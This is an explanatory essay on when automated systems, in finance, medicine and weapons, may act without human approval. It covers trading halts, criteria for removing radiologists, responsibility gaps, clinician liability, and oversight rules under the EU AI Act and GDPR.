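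There is little direct evidence for these warnings so far. The Bank of England is running simulations to find out whether AI agents would sell together in a crisis, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes a simpler experiment in which AI investors decided whether to withdraw money from a fund. Investors that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, all withdrew together, even when the economy was strong. Those that used large language models never withdrew in a strong economy, but were hard to predict when conditions were middling.

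This stylised game is far from a real market, but it suggests that the type of model matters. It also shows a limit of trading halts. A halt stops similar models from selling for 15 minutes, but if they are all still set to sell when trading resumes, prices will keep falling unless people use the time to override some of them or find other buyers.

### Stopping the market so that people have time

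In his 2010 *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that give markets time to recover. Pauses work in finance partly because a market has a fairly good safe state. While trading is paused, nobody loses money to a runaway program, and exchanges can cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. A Patriot crew cannot pause an incoming attack or undo a missile launch.

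The pause has to start automatically, because people are too slow to coordinate it. In March 2020, software halted the US share markets, but staff at CME Group stopped the related futures by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in that time. The options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. If one market stops and a linked one does not, programs can keep selling in the other, as shares kept falling in 2010 after some firms had paused.

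Restarting trading is a better job for people, as long as they have enough time and information. In fifteen minutes a firm can check its data, positions and software, although Knight's engineers did not find the fault in their system in 45. Futures now reopen five minutes before shares, so traders have some idea of what the shares are worth when the halt ends.

Stopping a whole market also does harm. An investor who urgently needs cash cannot sell, and a firm that has made only half of a paired trade keeps the risk that the other half would have offset. Stopping one firm's program does much less harm. If a limit had cut off Knight's router in the first second, the firm's customers could have sent their orders through another broker while the engineers looked for the fault.

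## Moral and legal arguments over removing the human

A trading halt works because trading can stop while people decide what to do. Where delay causes harm, people must decide in advance whether a machine may act without approval. Much of the debate about that decision comes from medicine and often concerns software that reads scans, which is seldom urgent. The arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a cardiac arrest or a missile attack.

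### Four criteria from spinal scans

Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*, discuss Spine AI, a neural network that measures how far the spinal canal has narrowed on an MRI scan. The condition, lumbar spinal stenosis, can be disabling but does not threaten life. They argue that a hospital may let such software work without a radiologist checking it if four criteria hold:

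1. The software is at least as accurate as human experts.
2. An error would put patients at little risk.
3. The gain in wellbeing from faster, cheaper or more accurate work is large.
4. The task is not an essentially human one. Measuring spines is repetitive, and radiologists lose little by giving it up.

The proposal removes only the radiologist. A surgeon would still examine the patient, look at the scan and decide whether to operate, and would probably catch a false alarm. Muyskens and colleagues say less about missed disease. Software that only measures narrowing would not report a tumour on the same scan. The tuberculosis software has the same weakness.

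They give more weight to the harm caused by delay. In some countries patients wait months for a reading, and some scans go unread. In Singapore, software cut reporting time from about 10 minutes to 3 with a radiologist still checking its measurements. At about 67,000 scans a year, that saves about 7,800 hours. Removing the radiologist would save at most another 3,350 hours or so. A well-staffed hospital can get 70% of the possible saving without removing anyone, so the case for removal is much stronger where no radiologist has even three minutes to check a scan.

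However, the evidence that Spine AI is accurate comes from Singapore, where it performed about as well as specialists after training on scans from Chinese, Malay, Indian and white patients. Muyskens and colleagues accept that it needs testing elsewhere. A rural African clinic might gain the most from the software while having the least evidence that it meets the accuracy criterion.

### When a mistake can kill

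Few systems in urgent care meet the low-risk criterion. If an automated defibrillator misses a shockable rhythm, the patient will probably die, but bystanders aren't expected to wait for a cardiologist before using one. The criteria are meant to show when removing the human is acceptable, and a system that fails one of them may still be acceptable for another reason. Muyskens and colleagues themselves mention a trial in Hong Kong of software that looks for bleeding in the brain with no human check.

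In emergencies, comparing the expected harm with and without the human makes more sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of patients with a certain brain bleed survive if treatment starts at once, 60% if it starts four hours later, and 40% if it never starts. Software detects 90% of these bleeds immediately. The only radiologist detects 95% but takes four hours to respond.

| Arrangement | Calculation for 100 patients | Survivors |
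|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 95 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 | 59 |
| Software alone | 90 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4 | 76 |
| Software starts treatment, and the radiologist later re-reads the scans it cleared | 90 × 0.8 + 9.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 78 |

The software is less accurate than the radiologist and its mistakes are often fatal, so it fails both the accuracy and the low-risk criteria. It still saves 17 more people. That advantage would disappear if the radiologist could respond fast enough for 78% of treated patients to survive.

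The example leaves out people without a bleed whom the software would wrongly treat, and counting them could change the answer if the treatment were brain surgery. The last row is also optimistic, because a bleed that the software misses is probably harder than average for a radiologist to spot too. But the example shows that a person can stop approving each action and still do useful work afterwards.

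### Delegating some cases and keeping others

A hospital can also remove the human from only some cases. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting patients into three routes: the AI decides alone, the clinician decides alone, or the clinician decides with the AI's help. The route depends on the type of task, the patient's history, the stakes, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and people.

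One example is COBIx, software that examines bowel biopsies. It could report some normal samples by itself. Abnormal samples would go to a pathologist with its findings, and blurred or folded slides would go to a pathologist without them. Bowel biopsies make up about 10% of a laboratory's tissue samples, and 30–40% of them are normal. So even if COBIx reported every normal one, pathologists would have only 3–4% fewer samples to examine.

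Jia and colleagues cite a study of breast screening in which this kind of division worked well. The AI reported the scans it classified as normal with high confidence, passed the others to radiologists, and alerted them if they missed something it had detected. Although improving either sensitivity or specificity usually worsens the other, sensitivity rose by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with radiologists working unaided.

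One argument is that intensive care is less suitable than image reading for AI acting without a human, because its patients vary so much and need constant adjustments. That seems right, but the obstacle is how much context a decision needs, not how urgent it is. A defibrillator acts in an extreme emergency but needs little information beyond the heart rhythm. A repeat prescription can wait for days, yet the right decision may depend on the patient's kidney function, other drugs and recent falls.

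An obvious objection to delegation is that software may fail on rare cases unlike anything in its training data. Jia and colleagues propose sending such cases to a person, but the software must first detect them, and neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar data. They therefore supplement the confidence score with fixed exclusions, such as tissue from another part of the gut. These catch only the oddities that somebody thought of. People also handle rare events badly, as the 737 MAX crews did, but a puzzled clinician can at least stop and ask a colleague.

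### When no person made the decision

Suppose that software reads a scan and clears a patient who then dies. No doctor saw the scan, the programmers could not have foreseen this particular error, and punishing a program makes no sense.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We hold people responsible for a machine because they control it, and control requires being able to predict what the machine will do. A machine that learns from experience may follow rules that its makers and operators did not write and could not have predicted, so blaming them would be unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

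Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. The programmer may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong target, the commander did not choose the target, and the machine cannot suffer a punishment. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

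For many existing systems, the gap in responsibility is smaller than these arguments suggest. The 737 MAX software and Knight Capital's order router were conventional automation, and investigators could identify the human decisions behind each disaster. The makers of a medical neural network can measure how often it fails, even though they cannot predict which patients will be affected. A health service that adopts the software knowing it misses one case in ten has chosen that risk and can take responsibility for it, as it does for an imperfect blood test.

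Sparrow considered a similar reply, that a commander who uses any inaccurate weapon accepts the risk of a stray shot. He answered that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for those choices. This is a serious objection to weapons that pick out people, which the Red Cross wants to ban. It is weaker against a battery that fires only at incoming missiles, because the commander has chosen the kind of target.

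Compensating victims is easier than assigning blame. An insurer can pay an injured patient without anyone proving fault, and Utah now requires malpractice insurance as a condition of its waivers for prescribing software. But bereaved families often want an explanation and an apology as well as money. A company can offer both, as Waymo did after the San Francisco blackout, but its apology may mean less than one from the person who made the mistake.

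The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, stated in a 2019 policy that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage liability for the systems' failures and must accept it. The association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that software should assist doctors and not replace them. Its 2023 principles call for set points at which a human intervenes, and for doctors to apply their judgement earlier when the potential harm is greater.

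Doctors have an interest in both positions, but that does not make the positions wrong. The principle of earlier intervention suits a cancer treatment that lasts for months. In a cardiac arrest, the potential harm is death and there is no time for a doctor to intervene, so people can intervene earlier only when they design or program the device.

### Consent and the right to contest

Muyskens and colleagues point out that patients rarely meet the radiologist, so most would not notice if software read their scans instead. This is a fair answer to the worry that medicine will become less human, but it does not address consent, because people may care who reads their scan even if they never meet that person. A clinic could tell patients when software reads their scans, and let those who object wait for a human reading where one is available.

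Emergencies leave no time to ask for consent. People with an implanted defibrillator can consent beforehand, and a bystander using an automated external defibrillator can reasonably assume that the person who collapsed wants to live. Others never consent, such as a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless taxi or an airman who flies past a missile battery. For them, the justification has to come from public rules and from evidence that the system makes them safer.

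Patients also want to be able to contest a decision. If prescribing software turns someone down, they can ask for a doctor before any harm occurs, but after a defibrillator delivers a shock, people can only seek an explanation and redress. A machine can be a better source of facts than a person, since a defibrillator records the heart rhythm it acted on, whereas a doctor has to remember what they saw. But a record of what a neural network received does not explain why it gave the answer it did.

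### Lost skills and machine-only care

If software does the routine work, people may lose the skills they need when it fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. These doctors were still doing the examinations themselves, so people whom software replaced completely would probably lose more skill.

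To prepare staff for a day when the software is down, a hospital can have them do some cases unaided, though this gives up some of the time the software saves. Training with the software is not a substitute. Trainees using Spine AI agreed with expert readings about as well as a specialist did, but that result doesn't measure how well they would manage without it.

Automation cannot erode specialists' skills where there are no specialists, but people object that the poor will get only machines while the rich also get doctors. Muyskens and colleagues think fairness favours automation because, as with the tuberculosis software, the alternative is often no reading at all. Their argument is persuasive when a patient needs a scan read today, but less so as a long-term plan, because a government with cheap software has less reason to train radiologists. They also concede that software cannot make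 up for a lack of scanners or surgeons. A health ministry could answer part of the objection by testing the software on local patients and continuing to train specialists.

### Would the removed human have helped?

Most objections to removing the human assume that the person would have caught the machine's mistakes. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The difference was small but real, at 0.23 standard deviations.

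In these experiments, combining people with AI tended to improve on both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so a human reviewer may now lower accuracy on more tasks. Many of the experiments had nothing to do with medicine, though, and an average across such varied tasks is weak evidence about any one hospital.

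In 2019, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues reviewed the early evidence on AI in medical imaging. In the 14 studies that tested software and health professionals on the same images, the software had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the professionals. Few of the studies they found had tested software in everyday practice. Jia and colleagues add that there is little evidence that having a clinician consider the AI's output in every case improves results overall. Seeing the AI's answer first can make a clinician fixate on the wrong diagnosis. The breast-screening study got better results by giving the AI and the radiologists different jobs.

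Nearly all of these comparisons measure how often answers are correct rather than whether patients recover. In a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. A better diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment, the patient can get that treatment, and the illness would not have cleared up anyway. The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, but it weakens any argument for or against removing the human that relies on diagnostic accuracy alone.

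### The clinician who absorbs the blame

*Clinician in the loop*, a critique in the BMJ (Toro-Tobon, 2026), describes a doctor who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's result, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they must justify the decision in writing and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

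Toro-Tobon reports that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, although the WHO lets tuberculosis software replace human readers. This advice assumes that busy clinicians can reliably detect the errors of complex software while caring for patients. The thyroid doctor is in a fairly good position to catch errors, having examined the patient, but a reviewer who sees only the software's conclusion has much less information.

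Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may end up absorbing legal blame as a heat sink absorbs heat. They compare this with collisions in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, leaving the driver legally in charge with no time to act. Lawton's declaration of interests includes being "a potential liability sink", but the legal reasoning is specific.

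In England, an injured patient will usually find it easier to sue the clinician than the developer. To win a product claim, the patient has to identify and prove a defect in software that even experts may not understand. Lawton and colleagues add that software sold without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the relevant 1987 law. The clinician's employer normally pays the damages, but only after the clinician is found to be at fault. The clinician may try to recover some of the cost from the developer, but the developer's contract may forbid it.

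Fear of liability can also distort the review. Muyskens and colleagues cite a study by Tobia and colleagues, which found that doctors reduce their legal risk by accepting AI advice to give standard care. This gives a reviewer who is unsure a good reason to agree with the machine.

Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for insurance that clinicians and developers would pay for jointly, which might spread the blame more fairly. Lawton and colleagues themselves prefer software that predicts the effects of each treatment and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient. This would give clinicians a real decision to make, but discussing the options takes time, so it would help little in emergencies.

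Removing a nominal reviewer would spare the clinician blame for mistakes they could not prevent. It could also leave the patient with only a difficult claim against the developer, so the law has to change along with the practice. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

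*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, except that two people must normally confirm a match by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A human on the loop, who supervises the system and can intervene, can therefore be enough. A system that acts too fast for anyone to intervene might also comply if people can monitor its record and adjust it or switch it off between actions, as doctors do with implanted defibrillators. The article does not apply yet, so no court can settle this.

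It was due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses that includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) notes that AI medical devices fall in the later group. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could keep using software released in 2027 indefinitely if it remains unchanged.

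The article does not cover many of the systems most relevant to split-second decisions. The act exempts military AI, and it does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably excludes most defibrillators. Regulators need only take the act's requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components in aircraft.

A nominal reviewer would not satisfy Article 14 if the product gave them too little information to judge its output, or no way to override it. If the product is well designed but a hospital gives the reviewer ten seconds per scan, the developer may have complied. The fault would then lie with the hospital, which has a separate duty under Article 26 to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

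The EU's data-protection supervisor sets a higher standard in its guidance (EDPS, 2025), counting oversight as effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that organisations should keep testing whether their human overseers are effective. A hospital could do this by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many its reviewers catch. Just telling reviewers about automation bias is unlikely to eliminate it.

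### Article 22 of the EU data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way.

A nominal reviewer, such as a doctor who approves everything unread, clearly does not provide meaningful human intervention. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Borderline cases remain because, as the consultation notes, nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

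A decision that a human merely rubber-stamps counts as fully automated. It can still be legal, but the organisation needs one of three exceptions. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* lists these as a contract that requires the decision, a law that permits it, and the person's explicit consent. The organisation must also provide safeguards. If it relies on a contract or consent, these include the person's right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

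The conditions for health data are stricter. A fully automated decision can use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient cannot consent. Hospitals can normally use such a patient's data to protect their life, but that ground does not cover fully automated decisions. AI that chose emergency treatment by itself would therefore probably need a specific law to permit it. A simple defibrillator may not need one if it does not process data about an identifiable person.

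The EU is revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The campaign group EDRi believes the original proposal would have weakened Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early Council draft dropped that change.

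### Medical devices that may act alone

Medical-device law requires manufacturers to show that a product is safe and works for its stated purpose. Neither American nor European rules generally require a clinician to approve each action, which is why defibrillators and insulin pumps are legal. The same is true of devices that use machine learning. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with the disease and 90% of those without it. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself.

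According to *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026), software that helps doctors choose a treatment is a medical device in the EU but can fall outside device regulation in the United States. To do so, it must meet certain criteria, such as supporting the doctor's decision without overriding it. Intensive-care software often fails these criteria because it gives a specific diagnosis or supports time-critical decisions.

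A doctor who has no time to consider why the software recommends something is not using it as support, so a nominal reviewer should not be enough to qualify software for the American exemption. But manufacturers have a reason to describe their products as support, because, as Lawton and colleagues point out, this makes them cheaper and quicker to bring to market than software that diagnoses by itself.

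Regulators could reduce this incentive by testing the software and clinicians together, at the pace clinicians would work in practice. If the clinicians catch hardly any of the software's errors in these tests, the manufacturer should have to provide the same evidence as for a product that acts alone.
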